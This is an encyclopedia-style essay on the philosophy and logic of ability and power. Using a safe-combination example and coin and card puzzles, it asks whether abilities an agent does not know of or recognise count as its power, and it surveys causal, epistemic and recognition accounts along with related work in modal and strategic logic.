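# Whether unknown or unrecognized abilities count as an agent's power

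## What is power, and where could knowledge come into it?

An agent's power is its capacity to bring about outcomes it might want, whether or not it ever uses that capacity. Philosophers, political theorists, logicians and, more recently, people who test AI systems all use "power" in roughly this sense, but they disagree about how much the agent has to know. One person may be physically able to enter the combination to a safe but not know what it is. Another may have a skill she thinks she lost years ago. It is unclear whether abilities like these count as part of a person's power, and the answer affects what we expect her to do, what we blame her for and what we keep out of her reach.

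It is generally agreed that an agent can have a power without using it. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argued against the Megarians, a school of philosophers who held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so that a man who is not building cannot build. Aristotle replied that to be a builder is to be able to build, so on the Megarian view a man stops being a builder whenever he stops building. Since people acquire such a skill only by learning it, he would presumably have to relearn it before he could build again.

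Things without minds have unexercised powers too, as a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "power" for all such possibilities, in both objects and agents, and reserves "ability" for a power that relates an agent to an action. Speaking French is an action, so the power to speak it is an ability. The power to understand a French sentence is a different kind of power, because understanding a sentence typically isn't an action.

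In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes the core of an agent's power as the capacity to obtain what the agent might want, and uses the example of John Stuart Mill to show that an agent can have this power without using it. Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. He could not give it up without a change in the law.

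An agent's "capacity" to produce an outcome can mean that some action within the agent's reach would produce it, or that the outcome would come about if the agent favored it. Abizadeh uses the second reading to test whether an agent has the power to obtain something. The two readings agree in Mill's case because he knew exactly what he held. They give different answers for a person who wants a safe open but does not know the code. The right movement is within her reach, but wanting the safe open will not lead her to it.

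### Four people at one safe

The safe has a long history in this debate. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to write down in formal logic what a program would need in order to reason about its own actions. Their rule for an ordinary safe was simple enough: if a person is at the safe and has a key that fits, then using the key leaves the safe open. When they wrote the matching rule for a combination safe, the clause about having something dropped out. Anyone who works the dial according to the combination opens the safe, and there is nothing he needs to have. He does need to know the combination, though, so they added a term for the person's own idea of it. A person with some idea of the combination can dial that idea, and the safe opens if the idea matches the real combination. (By this rule a correct hunch counts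 as knowledge, which is generous.)

Philosophers have used the same case. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) describes a woman called Maisy facing a safe whose combination she does not know, and observes that she has the skill and opportunity to open it but lacks the information.

To separate the different things a person might fail to know, suppose there are four people at the safe, which has a keypad and a six-digit code. All four have working hands, nothing stands in their way, and each has time for one attempt. Ann knows the code. Ben knows there is a code but not what it is. Cara believes she has forgotten the code but would enter it correctly if she tried. Dan does not realize that the panel in front of him is a safe.

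| Person | What the person lacks | What would make up the lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nothing | Nothing needed |
| Ben | Knowledge of which digits to press | Someone tells him the digits |
| Cara | The belief that she can open the safe | Someone persuades her to try |
| Dan | Any awareness that there is a safe to open, and so the code as well | Someone tells him what the panel is, and then the digits |

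If Ben had unlimited attempts instead of one, he could try all million six-digit codes in about 58 days, at five seconds each and without sleep. He would also know from the start that this plan would open the safe. How much his ignorance of the code limits him therefore depends on how many attempts and how much time he has.

All four people have the *causal ability* to open the safe, because each has an available action that would open it, whatever they know. For all of them, that action is pressing those six digits in that order. *Epistemic ability* also requires the agent to know, of a particular available action, that it would bring about the outcome. Ann has this ability as well. Ben does not, because he knows that some entry opens the safe but doesn't know of any particular entry that it does. *Doing without action types*, by Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, describes the general case,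 in which an agent has an action that guarantees a result but doesn't know which of her actions guarantees it.

Causal ability is different from the possibility of succeeding by luck. The philosopher Alfred Mele recognizes a very weak kind of ability, *simple ability*, which an agent can show by doing something even by accident. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) links simple ability to a rule in one logic of action, that an agent is able to bring about whatever she does bring about. By this standard, a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. But she lacked the causal ability to do so, because no throw available to her guaranteed a six. Ben has the causal ability to open the safe even on the day he guesses wrong, because one of the entries available to him is guaranteed to open it.

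Ben is only uncertain, but Dan's problem is *unawareness*, which means never having thought of an option or an outcome. If someone offered them both a reward for opening the safe, Ben would enter six digits as a guess, while Dan would go looking for a safe. Finding the six digits on a slip of paper wouldn't help Dan, because he has no idea that they belong to the panel.

Cara's case is harder to classify. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief may say that she no longer knows the code, because she would not endorse any six digits as the right ones. Someone who judges knowledge by how she would perform may say that she does know it and is wrong about her own memory. Either way, she has an *unrecognized ability*, an ability that an agent would exercise successfully if it tried but does not believe it has.

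### Competence, opportunity and information

Philosophers of action also distinguish general from specific abilities, and the code might seem to fit this distinction. A *general ability* is a standing competence. A *specific ability* is that competence together with the opportunity to use it now. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court. Similarly, Ann still has a general ability to open the safe when she is at home in bed.

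Ben's case is harder to classify. He has the opportunity and can press keys as well as Ann can, but he doesn't know the code. Knowing the code could count as part of Ann's competence, since she carries it with her, but she can give it to Ben over the phone in a few seconds, which she couldn't do with a tennis serve. And if the owner resets the safe overnight, Ann can no longer open it at will in the morning, although nothing in her has changed. So it seems better to treat information as a third ingredient, alongside competence and opportunity, as Schwarz's remark about Maisy suggests.

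*Know-how*, the knowledge of how to do something as distinct from the knowledge that something is so, seems to connect knowledge with power, but how closely is disputed. On the view associated with Gilbert Ryle, knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold instead that a person knows how to do something when she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it. A common objection to Ryle cites a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down the slope but can still teach others to ski, which suggests that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. Defenders of the link between know-how and ability reply that the instructor still has the ability in a looser sense, because she would be able to ski in other circumstances.

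The opposite gap, ability without know-how, matters in the safe example. *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) allows that an agent may have more abilities than he realizes, so it ties knowing how to reach a goal to the abilities he is aware of. Ben does not know how to open this safe, though he knows how people open safes in general. Ryle's view and Stanley and Williamson's may give different results for Cara. If her reliable success at dialing is an ability, then on Ryle's view she knows how to open the safe. On Stanley and Williamson's view, she must know of those six digits that pressing them is a way to open it, which brings back the dispute about whether she knows the code.

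Ann's knowledge lets her open the safe deliberately, though she could make the same movements without it. Weatherson (2024), in *Power*, makes this point about a phone. Anyone could type the right passcode, but a person who knows it can unlock the phone deliberately, which makes the unlocking a rational action rather than a lucky guess. Târziu (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge*, describes the advantage as a rise in the likelihood that a person's dealings with the world succeed. Târziu grants that people can often do without the knowledge what they could have done with it, for instance by pure luck. This view is weaker than that of Francis Bacon, the source of the saying that knowledge is power, who wrote that "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced". Taken literally, Bacon's claim is false of Ben, who has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe.

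The two accounts disagree about someone who knows only part of the combination. Suppose Ben has watched someone enter the first five digits, which raises his chance on a single guess from one in a million to one in ten. If knowledge matters because it raises the odds, Ben already has some of Ann's advantage. If it matters because it lets a person open the safe on purpose, knowing that what she does will work, Ben doesn't have that advantage yet, because he still has to guess the last digit.

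### Three answers

The *causal answer* is that power requires no knowledge. If some action open to the agent would bring about the outcome, the agent has the power to bring it about, so Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all have the power to open the safe. "Power" has this sense in stit theory (for "seeing to it that"), a branch of logic that studies what agents can guarantee by their choices. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) uses "causal ability" for an agent's power to see to it that something holds, and notes that the notion leaves out all mental attitudes, including awareness. The causal answer lets us work out an agent's powers from the actions open to it and their effects, without considering its mental states. But it also gives agents a very long list of powers. For example, anybody with a telephone has the power to ring any number in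 the world, even a secret one.

On the *epistemic answer*, an agent has the power only if they know which action works. Ann has the power, while Ben and Dan do not. Cara has it only if what she would dial from memory counts as something she knows. The philosophers Horty and Pacuit extended stit theory to express this sense of ability. They added kinds of action, so that the theory can represent an agent's knowing that a particular kind of action will work.

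The *recognition answer* adds that the agent must believe, or at least be aware, that it can bring the outcome about. On this answer, only Ann has the power to open the safe. The reasoning is that people choose among the options they think they have, and Cara and Dan don't think they have this one. The answer also implies that a friend who tells Cara "go on, you still remember it" can give her a power by changing her belief about what she can do, even though she would have dialed the same numbers if she had tried before.

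McCarthy and Hayes had a similar list for computer programs. In their weakest sense, a program can achieve a goal if some routine would achieve it and there is room for that routine in memory, even if the program has no information that the routine exists. This is the causal answer almost word for word. In a stronger sense, the routine exists and information in the program's memory implies that it will work, by a proof the program can check. This is close to the epistemic answer. In the remaining sense, the program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the routine if the program ever takes on the goal. This depends on what would happen if the program tried, regardless of what it believes, so Cara would pass a test of this kind but fail the recognition answer.

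McCarthy and Hayes wrote that "One should not look for a single best notion of *can*," since each notion is useful in some circumstances. For example, people say that a man can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, but they say yes when asked whether he could dial that particular string of digits.

The circumstances do support different conclusions. Someone who wants to predict the next minute at the safe needs to know what Ann wants, and can nearly ignore Ben. Cara is harder to predict, because what she does depends on whether something makes her try. Blame depends on knowledge in a similar way. Schwarz supposes that opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, and that Maisy knows that some combination she could dial would open it. We still would not blame her for leaving it shut, though we would blame Ann.

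The owner of the safe has different worries. A list of the people who say they know the code would include Ann but leave out Cara, who can open the safe today. It would also leave out Ben, who could open it on purpose after overhearing one telephone call or spending a couple of months alone with the keypad. Resetting the code would remove Ann's and Cara's epistemic ability to open the safe. None of the four would then have that ability, though all of them would still have the causal one.

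## Can you open a safe if you do not know the combination?

The natural answer is that Ben can't open the safe, because he doesn't know the code. But he can press any six digits he likes, and if the code is 170492, pressing those digits is all it takes to open the safe. An analysis of "S can do A" has to explain either how the answer could still be no or why "no" sounds right when it is wrong.

### Possible cases

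On the *possibility analysis*, "S can do A" is true if S does A in some relevant possible case. A possible case is a complete way things might go, and it is relevant if it matches the actual world on the facts the speaker is holding fixed. The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the analysis its modern form in the 1970s, and it covers many uses of "can". As Schwarz explains, "Hydrangeas can grow here" means that hydrangeas do grow in some possible case with the same soil and climate. If Charley is a pianist with a broken arm, the truth of "Charley can play the piano" depends on whether the speaker holds the broken arm fixed.

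A speaker discussing Ben would naturally hold fixed his working hands, the keypad, the code and the single attempt. None of these stops him from pressing 170492, so there is a relevant possible case in which he presses it and the safe opens. "Ben can open the safe" is therefore true.

Holding Ben's ignorance fixed as well makes no difference, because people who don't know a code can still hit on it by chance. Excluding the cases in which he succeeds by luck doesn't help either. Schwarz points out that whenever Maisy, the safe-opener in his own example, deliberately dials the right number, she also opens the safe by luck. If we excluded such cases for Ben, we would have to deny that he can press 170492, even though he plainly can.

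Schwarz keeps the possible cases but is stricter about what counts as doing the act, as speakers already are. If a woman's left arm is paralyzed, we say she can't move it, although she could pick it up with her right hand, because we mean moving it with its own muscles. Similarly, when we say Ben can't open the safe, we mean opening it the way Ann would.

Schwarz defines Ann's way in terms of intentions. An act is under a person's *volitional control* if some change in what she intends would cause her to do it. The change has to be one she could really make, and someone with a severe phobia of spiders could not really intend to pick one up. If Ben intended to press 170492, he would open the safe, so opening it is under his volitional control. Schwarz says Ben can open the safe *effectively*, which is close to what the previous section called causal ability.

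A person can open the safe *transparently* if she also knows which intention would do it. Ben can't, because he knows only that one of a million possible intentions would open it. This is why Schwarz thinks the transparent sense matters when we tell people what they ought to do. It makes sense to advise Maisy to dial a particular number, but not to open the safe, however much good that would do, because she would not know how to follow that advice.

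The knowledge requirement is too strict as it stands. Schwarz imagines Dotty, alone in a room whose only door is unlocked, though she believes it is locked. She can open it simply by deciding to, but she doesn't know this, because she thinks nothing would open it. Schwarz therefore requires only that she know the decision would work if opening the door is in her control at all, which she does. If the room had three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a locked door would lock the unlocked one too, Dotty could get out only by luck. Ben is in that position with a million doors. Cara is more like Dotty with one door, because if someone convinced her that she could open the safe, she would have little doubt about which digits to press.

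In its final form, Schwarz's account replaces knowledge with good reason to believe. S can do A transparently if, in some relevant possible case, S does A because of an intention that itself gives S good reason to believe, on the assumption that A is in her control, that she will do A. Suppose a brain scanner would signal to Maisy as soon as she formed the intention to dial the right number. She would then know that she was about to open the safe, but her knowledge would come from the signal rather than from the intention itself, so Schwarz thinks she still can't open it in the sense in which Ann can.

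The transparent sense therefore depends on evidence rather than skill. If a time traveler tells a hopeless darts player that her next throw will hit the bullseye, Schwarz is willing to say that she can transparently hit it. He also says that someone can recite the first ten digits of π if they give the right sequence a 40 percent chance and every other sequence much less. By that standard, Ben could open the safe on a hunch he thought was probably wrong. This seems too generous, and it is much weaker than epistemic ability, which requires him to know.

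### What would happen if he tried

G. E. Moore proposed a different account in 1912, the *conditional analysis*, on which S can do A if S would do A if S tried to. This fits the natural answer about Ben. If he tried to open the safe, he would press six digits at random and almost certainly fail. If he tried to press 170492, he would succeed. The answers can therefore differ for opening the safe and pressing the digits, even though the same finger movements would do both.

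Luck is a problem for the conditional analysis. Suppose Ben always guesses his own date of birth when he has to guess a code, and his date of birth, 17 April 1992, happens to match the combination. He would open the safe if he tried, so on the conditional analysis he can open it. Schwarz makes the same objection with a case in which Maisy would, by luck, dial the right number first. He adds that on a popular view of conditionals, if someone tries and succeeds, then it is true that she would succeed if she tried. Every lucky success would then prove that the person had the ability.

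There are older objections too. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it reminds him of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He tried and failed, so the conditional is false, although he seems to have had the ability.

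Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, add a case of misinformation. The elevator in John's building is miswired, so the button marked 1 goes to the basement and the button marked B goes to the first floor. John doesn't know this. If he tries to avoid either floor, he will press the button marked for the other and end up on the floor he was trying to avoid. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can't avoid the basement and can't avoid the first floor, which is absurd, since he will go to only one of them.

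### Which actions are available

Their own *act conditional analysis* adds one step. S can do A if there is some *practically available* action, either A itself or something else, such that S would do A if S tried to do that action. In their version of the golf case, a skilled player misses an easy shot onto the green. He was able to make it because aiming to the right of a certain tree was available to him, and the ball would have reached the green if he had aimed there. The man with the phobia can't take the candy because taking it is not available to him. John is unable to avoid a floor only if he would end up there whichever available action he tried. This can't be true of both floors, so he can't be unable to avoid both.

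Whether Ben can open the safe depends on which actions are practically available to him. If pressing 170492 is available, he can open the safe, because he would open it if he tried to press those digits. If only "opening the safe" is available, the answer depends on what would happen if he tried to do that, and he would be guessing the combination.

Mandelkern and colleagues settle this with a case from Timothy Williamson. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and may press one. The seventh wins a prize, but she doesn't know that. They say that an action is practically available only if the agent could reasonably decide on it, given the goal that the sentence mentions. This normally requires her to know whether the action is a way of reaching that goal. Lizzie doesn't know whether pressing the seventh button is a way of winning, so pressing it isn't available to her when the question is whether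 she can win, though it is when the question is whether she can press the seventh button. By the same rule, pressing 170492 is not practically available to Ben as a way of opening the safe.

Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "Lizzie can win the prize" is neither determinately true nor determinately false. Winning is available to her in a trivial way, since she knows that winning is a way of winning. But there is no definite fact about which button she would press if she tried to win.

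To make the judgment vivid, Mandelkern and colleagues put the hundred buttons in the cockpit of a falling plane, where one turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie called out "I can!", they would rightly hold it against her later. But they would also hold a false answer against her, so the case doesn't show that her answer lacks a truth value. When Ben's odds of opening the safe are one in a million, "he can't open it" sounds simply true. Mandelkern and colleagues allow for something like this, since they say a theory on which such conditionals are probably false would suit them equally well.

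They call this the *subjective* reading and take it to be the default. It describes the agent's situation only as far as she knows it. There is also an *objective* reading, which includes all the relevant facts. A bystander who knows which button wins can truly say that Lizzie can win and just has to push the seventh. Given a description that included the winning button, she would know that pressing it was a way to win. Ben can therefore open the safe on the objective reading.

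The objective reading is more demanding than bare possibility. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine an expert, Smith, and a small child, Susie, playing with darts that neither knows are slightly heavier than usual. On this reading, Smith can hit the bullseye and just has to allow for the weight. Susie can't, although she might hit it by luck, because there is no throw she could attempt that would definitely work. The objective reading therefore requires skill but not knowledge of the weight. Causal ability has the same limits, which is why it covers Ben at the keypad but not someone rolling a die.

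Kearl and Wallace argue in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that the subjective reading goes wrong when people are mistaken about themselves. Mari has the candy phobia, but a therapist has convinced her that she doesn't. As far as she knows, taking a piece is a sensible thing to decide on, so the subjective reading implies that she can take one. In fact she can't even try. The objective reading avoids this mistake by taking her phobia into account, but it also takes the safe's combination into account, and so implies that Ben can open the safe. To get the result that Mari can't take the candy and Ben can't open the safe, an analysis has to require both that the action is open to the agent and that the agent knows it would work. Schwarz's first version of the transparent sense imposes both requirements.

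Ben's birthday habit is a problem for the act conditional analysis even on the subjective reading. Opening the safe is available to him, and if he tried to open it he would enter his date of birth and succeed, so the analysis implies that he can open it. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether "can" requires a non-accidental link between the agent and the result, but they are inclined to think that hearers merely infer one. On Schwarz's account, Ben can't open the safe transparently, because he has no reason to expect his birthday to work.

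### Picking a red card

Anthony Kenny thought that no possibility analysis could be right. His best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, uses a pack of cards lying face down. If asked, I can pick out a card that is either red or black. But I can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one, because the cards all look alike.

Possibility works differently. If I pick a red-or-black card in some possible case, then the card in that case is red or it is black. So there is a possible case in which I pick a red card or one in which I pick a black card. In modal logic, where ◇ means "possibly", ◇(A ∨ B) implies ◇A ∨ ◇B. If "can" expressed possibility, I could pick a red card or I could pick a black card, but Kenny says that I can do neither.

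One reply is that ability concerns sets of possible cases rather than single ones. Mark Brown proposes that I can do A if I have access to a set of cases in all of which I do A. We can think of the set as all the ways one action might turn out. Whichever card I take, it is red or black in every case in the set, but it isn't red in every case. So, as Kenny held, I can pick a card that is red or black, but I can't pick a red one.

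But the pack is already in some order. If the seventeenth card from the top is red, then taking the seventeenth card gets me a red card in every case in which the pack is as it actually is. To get Kenny's verdict, the set must also contain cases in which the pack is in a different order, and the only reason to include those is that I don't know the order. So I am in Ben's position with better odds. I have the causal ability to pick a red card, and what I lack is the information about which card to take. (Logicians build this kind of ignorance into their models of action.)

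Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* uses a version with darts for the same purpose, but the obstacle in it is a lack of control. Clem throws well enough to hit the board every time, but she can't control which part she hits. She can hit the top or the bottom part, but she can't hit the top part, and she can't hit the bottom part. No information would help her, because she has no throw that reliably goes to the top. The person with the cards has the causal ability that Clem lacks, so only the card case is evidence that "can" sometimes requires knowledge.

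Schwarz accepts Kenny's verdicts for the transparent sense of "can", because I may have good reason to expect a red or black card without having good reason to expect either color in particular. In the effective sense, he says, it is trivially true that I can draw a red card. Mandelkern and colleagues say instead that "I can draw a red card or I can draw a black card" is true, even though neither half is determinately true.

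### When luck succeeds

Suppose Ben guesses, with no birthday habit to help him, and the safe opens. Kenny's other objection to the possibility analysis was that success doesn't prove ability, since a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without being able to do it again. In Mele's terms, both the darts player and Ben had the simple ability, because they did it. They lacked the *intentional ability*, which requires some control over what one does. Philosophers disagree about how much control it takes, and it may be a matter of degree. Ben seems to have more control over whether the safe opens if he has seen the first five digits than if he has seen none.

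Unlike the darts player, who has no way of choosing the same throw again, Ben can repeat his success at will if he remembers what he pressed. His success showed that an effective action had been open to him all along, and he learned which action it was. A lucky success at a keypad is therefore good evidence of causal ability, while a lucky throw is very weak evidence of it.

Santorio gives a linguistic argument that success doesn't entail ability. If it did, "If Maria will hit the target out of sheer luck, she is able to hit it" would be a logical truth, but it sounds wrong. Yet "Susie is unable to hit the board, but she will hit it by sheer luck" sounds like a contradiction. So inability seems to rule out success, even though success doesn't guarantee ability. In ordinary logic that combination is impossible, because "if she does it, she is able to" and "if she is unable to, she doesn't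 do it" are equivalent.

In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio proposes that "able" carries a background requirement, and that when the requirement fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. The requirement, which Santorio calls dependence, is that the person's own features, together with the laws of nature and some background facts, settle whether she does the thing. To test this, we keep the person as she is, suppose that she sets out to do it, and let other circumstances vary within limits. With the code fixed, Ann opens the safe every time. Ben sometimes opens it but usually doesn't, so it is neither true nor false that he is able to. The Ben with the birthday habit, who always presses 170492, passes this test as well, because the code has to count as background for Ann to pass.

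Santorio reports that Boylan, one of Mandelkern's co-authors, holds in *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2022) that success entails ability when we talk about the past, but not when we talk about the present or the future. On this view, if Ben will open the safe by guessing, it doesn't follow that he can open it, but once he has opened it, it follows that he was able to. Santorio suspects that the past tense distorts the evidence, since "was able to" often means little more than "did". Schwarz likewise notes that "Maisy was able to open the safe, but she didn't" sounds odd, even though people can have abilities they don't use. Past-tense sentences are therefore poor evidence about what Ben could do before he guessed.

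### Could both answers be right?

Perhaps "can" has more than one use, so that Ben can open the safe in one sense but not in another. Other examples give good evidence for this. In one of Schwarz's, Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favorite piece. He can play Eddie's favorite piece in the sense that he can play the sonata, but not in the sense that he could do it if Eddie simply asked for his favorite. When we say that Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds, only the effective sense is natural, because we don't mean that he can choose to finish in exactly that time.

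Schwarz disagrees with Mandelkern and colleagues about where the two senses come from. Mandelkern and colleagues compare them with two senses of "ought": what a person ought to do given her information, and what she ought to do given all the facts. Schwarz replies that an "if" clause can supply missing information to an "ought" but not to a "can". "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" still sounds false. Maisy herself has to have the number, not just the speaker or the listener.

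Context also affects how much a speaker takes for granted. Santorio notes that it is odd to say Ava is able to win a fair lottery, but much less odd if only people whose names begin with A are allowed to win. Similarly, if the safe had a fingerprint lock as well as a code, and accepted Ben's fingerprint but not Dan's, we might well say Ben could open it and Dan couldn't, even though neither knew the code.

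The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the objection that a person's abilities shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. But the reply doesn't require them to. Ben's hands and his ignorance of the combination are the same in every conversation, while the word "can" picks out different properties of his in different conversations.

People tend to move towards yes as they think about the question. Mandelkern and colleagues give an argument that leads them there. Lizzie can push each of the buttons, and one of them is the winning button, so she can push the winning button and therefore can win. They think that someone who had said she couldn't win might reasonably take it back on hearing this. Schwarz admits that the longer he thinks about sentences like "Maisy can open the safe", the more inclined he is to call them true. He suggests that it is easier to drop a restriction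 on what counts as opening the safe than to bring it back. A defender of the causal answer might say instead that people who change their answer are correcting a mistake. But a passenger who went through this reasoning on the falling plane would be no more use to the crew than before, so there must also be a sense of "can" in which the answer stays no.

The reply from context therefore explains the word "can", but it doesn't settle which sense a theory of power should use. Kearl and Wallace warn in general against inferring the nature of ability from the meaning of "can". Their main objection to the act conditional analysis is that it assumes the ability to try things, which itself needs explaining. Ben's case depends instead on whether "power" should follow the effective sense or the transparent one, since nobody doubts that he can try to press keys. English speakers use both senses.

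### Knowing how without being able

Ben can make the right movements but doesn't know which ones they are. The retired ski instructor, by contrast, seemed to have know-how without ability. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, discusses a case in which the pianist Rachmaninov permanently damages a finger. He remembers exactly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto but can no longer manage some of the runs. It seems true both that he knows how to play the concerto and that he isn't able to. Boylan's other example is a different ski instructor, Alice, who has never been able to ski but knows exactly what to tell her students to do.

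Small changes to the story reverse the judgment about know-how. Suppose Rachmaninov is choosing the program for a tour next month. He has mastered some of his *Preludes* with the injured hand but hasn't worked out how to play the concerto with it. Now it sounds right to say that he knows how to play the *Preludes* but not the concerto. If he later succeeds with one finger fewer, we would say he has relearned how to play it, which would make no sense if he had known all along. Similarly, it would be faintly ridiculous to watch Alice fall over and say that she knows how to ski.

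Boylan's explanation is that "knows how to" contains a hidden "can", which may concern what a person can do as things are or what she could have done if some facts had been different. Other phrases, such as "know where to", work the same way. Someone who asks at midnight where to buy a newspaper might hear "I don't know, everywhere I know is shut" or "I do know where, but it's shut", and both answers would be honest. Rachmaninov knows a way he could play the concerto if he weren't injured, but he doesn't know a way he can play it now. On Boylan's view, a person can still know how to do something after losing the ability, but know-how always involves an ability she has or would have had in other circumstances.

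When we imagine those other circumstances, we may change a person's body or surroundings, but Boylan holds that we keep her knowledge as it is. He thinks ordinary ability also has a knowledge component. A hiker in perfect condition who has forgotten the way isn't able to lead her friends back to camp, though she could take every step of the route. Carlotta Pavese describes a swimmer, Mary, who loses her memory of how to swim while her body stays the same, and says Mary is still able to swim. Boylan disagrees, because Mary would drown if someone threw her into the pool.

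The hiker is in much the same position as Ben, and Boylan's verdict on her supports the epistemic answer, at least for the everyday use of "able". In the safe example, Ann would be in Rachmaninov's position if both her hands were in plaster. She would still know how to open the safe, in one sense, but she couldn't press the keys. She could still get it open if she could read out the digits to someone nearby.

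## How does logic separate having a winning move from knowing which move wins?

Logicians describe a situation as a set of possible states and list the moves open to an agent in each state. They can then avoid the word "can" by writing each sense of ability as a separate condition. Even in a very small game, an agent may meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

### A coin under a cup

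Someone lays a coin heads up on a table and covers it with a cup. Eva, who did not see the coin being placed, has one chance to name the side facing up, and she wins if she is right. She knows the rules.

There are two possible states, H (heads up) and T (tails up), and two moves.

| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| Eva says "heads" | wins | loses |
| Eva says "tails" | loses | wins |

Nothing Eva has seen tells H apart from T, so she can't rule out either. In these logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every state she can't rule out. Let s be the actual state, let a be any move open to Eva, and let t be any state she can't rule out, which always includes s itself. Three conditions then describe her position:

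1. Some move wins in the actual state: ∃a Win(a, s).
2. In every state she can't rule out, some move wins: ∀t ∃a Win(a, t).
3. Some single move wins in all the states she can't rule out: ∃a ∀t Win(a, t).

The first condition holds because "heads" wins in H. The second holds because "heads" wins in H and "tails" wins in T, so Eva knows that she has a winning move. The third fails because "heads" loses in T and "tails" loses in H, so there is no move that she knows will win. If the cup were made of glass, she could rule out T, and "heads" would satisfy all three conditions.

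The first condition is causal ability and the third is epistemic ability. The second is easy to mistake for the third because they differ only in the order of "every" and "some". But every lock in a building may have a key that opens it even if no single key opens them all. In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017) call the second condition the *de dicto* reading of knowing how and the third the *de re* reading. They accept only the *de re* reading, as Stanley and Williamson do.

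Ben at the safe is in Eva's position, with a million states and a million moves instead of two. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2024), in *Ability and knowledge*, describe a more ordinary case, in which a hacker has broken into Alice's cloud account. To get it back, she must sign in from her trusted device, which is either her laptop or her remote desktop computer. She doesn't know which, and using the wrong one will lock her out for good. She tries the desktop, but the trusted device was the laptop. In their logic, S means that some available action guarantees a result, K means that the agent knows something, and H means that she knows how to get the result. Before Alice chooses, S is true of her, and so is K applied to S, but H is false. They conclude that she is causally responsible for any abuse of her data, but not responsible in the sense that depends on what she knew.

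All three conditions are all-or-nothing. If the coin landed heads 99 times in 100, Eva still couldn't rule out T, so she would fail the third condition, just as Ben does with odds of one in a million. These logics ignore the odds, which numerical measures of power can take into account.

### Plans that depend on hidden facts

A *strategy* is a plan that gives the agent a move for every state she might be in. Eva has four: always say "heads", always say "tails", name the side that is up, and name the side that is down. Naming the side that is up wins in both states, but she can't follow this plan because it requires her to say different things in H and T, and she can't tell which state she is in.

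Logicians therefore ask for a *uniform* strategy, one that gives the same move in any two states the agent can't tell apart. Only the first two of Eva's strategies are uniform. Fervari and colleagues add that the agent must be able to carry out the chosen move in all the states it can't tell apart.

Uniformity isn't enough for know-how, though. "Always say heads" is uniform, and it wins because the coin happens to be heads up. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of ability. An agent has *objective* ability if her strategy wins from the actual starting position, and *subjective* ability if it wins from every position she can't tell apart from it. Eva has the objective ability to win but not the subjective one.

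These ideas are now standard in alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe what a group of agents can guarantee over time, whatever everyone else does. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) uses two versions of the logic's ability operator. One allows strategies that depend on hidden facts, and the paper interprets it as what agents might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". The other requires the agents to identify a strategy as well as execute it, so the strategy must be uniform and must win from every state the agents can't rule out. The paper compares this to poker and bridge, where a player looks for a strategy that wins whatever cards the opponents hold.

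In Eva's game, objective ability and ability with lucky guesses are equivalent, but they differ if the hidden fact arises later. Suppose someone tosses the coin only after the game starts, and it lands under the cup. Whichever word Eva plans to say, the coin may land the other way, so no uniform strategy guarantees a win and she lacks the objective ability. But naming the side that is up would still win every time, so she has the ability in the lucky-guess sense. Once the coin lands, she also has the objective ability, although nothing about her has changed. The causal answer to the question about power therefore needs to specify which of these two abilities it refers to when a plan takes several steps.

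If an agent can't achieve something even with lucky guesses, it can't achieve it without them. An agent's causal abilities, which include what it could achieve by lucky guesses, therefore set an upper limit on its epistemic ones. Jamroga and colleagues use this limit as a shortcut because it is much easier to compute. The time needed to check ability with lucky guesses grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Checking ability without them is NP-hard, so there is no fast general method unless P = NP.

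### Which move is it?

The third condition assumes that Eva can make the same move in two different states. Logicians took some time to define "the same move".

McCarthy and Hayes first defined "can" without mentioning knowledge. They modeled the world as a system of connected machines. Under this definition, a machine can bring about a result if replacing its outputs with some sequence of signals would produce that result. This extends the first condition over time. To allow for ignorance, they then called it *feasible* to dial what one believes a combination to be, but not to dial a combination one doesn't know.

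This caused a problem because their notation let them replace any expression with another that stood for the same thing. If the combination is 34125, then dialing the combination and dialing 34125 are the same act, but someone who doesn't know the combination can follow only the second description. They therefore had to discuss feasibility outside their formal language.

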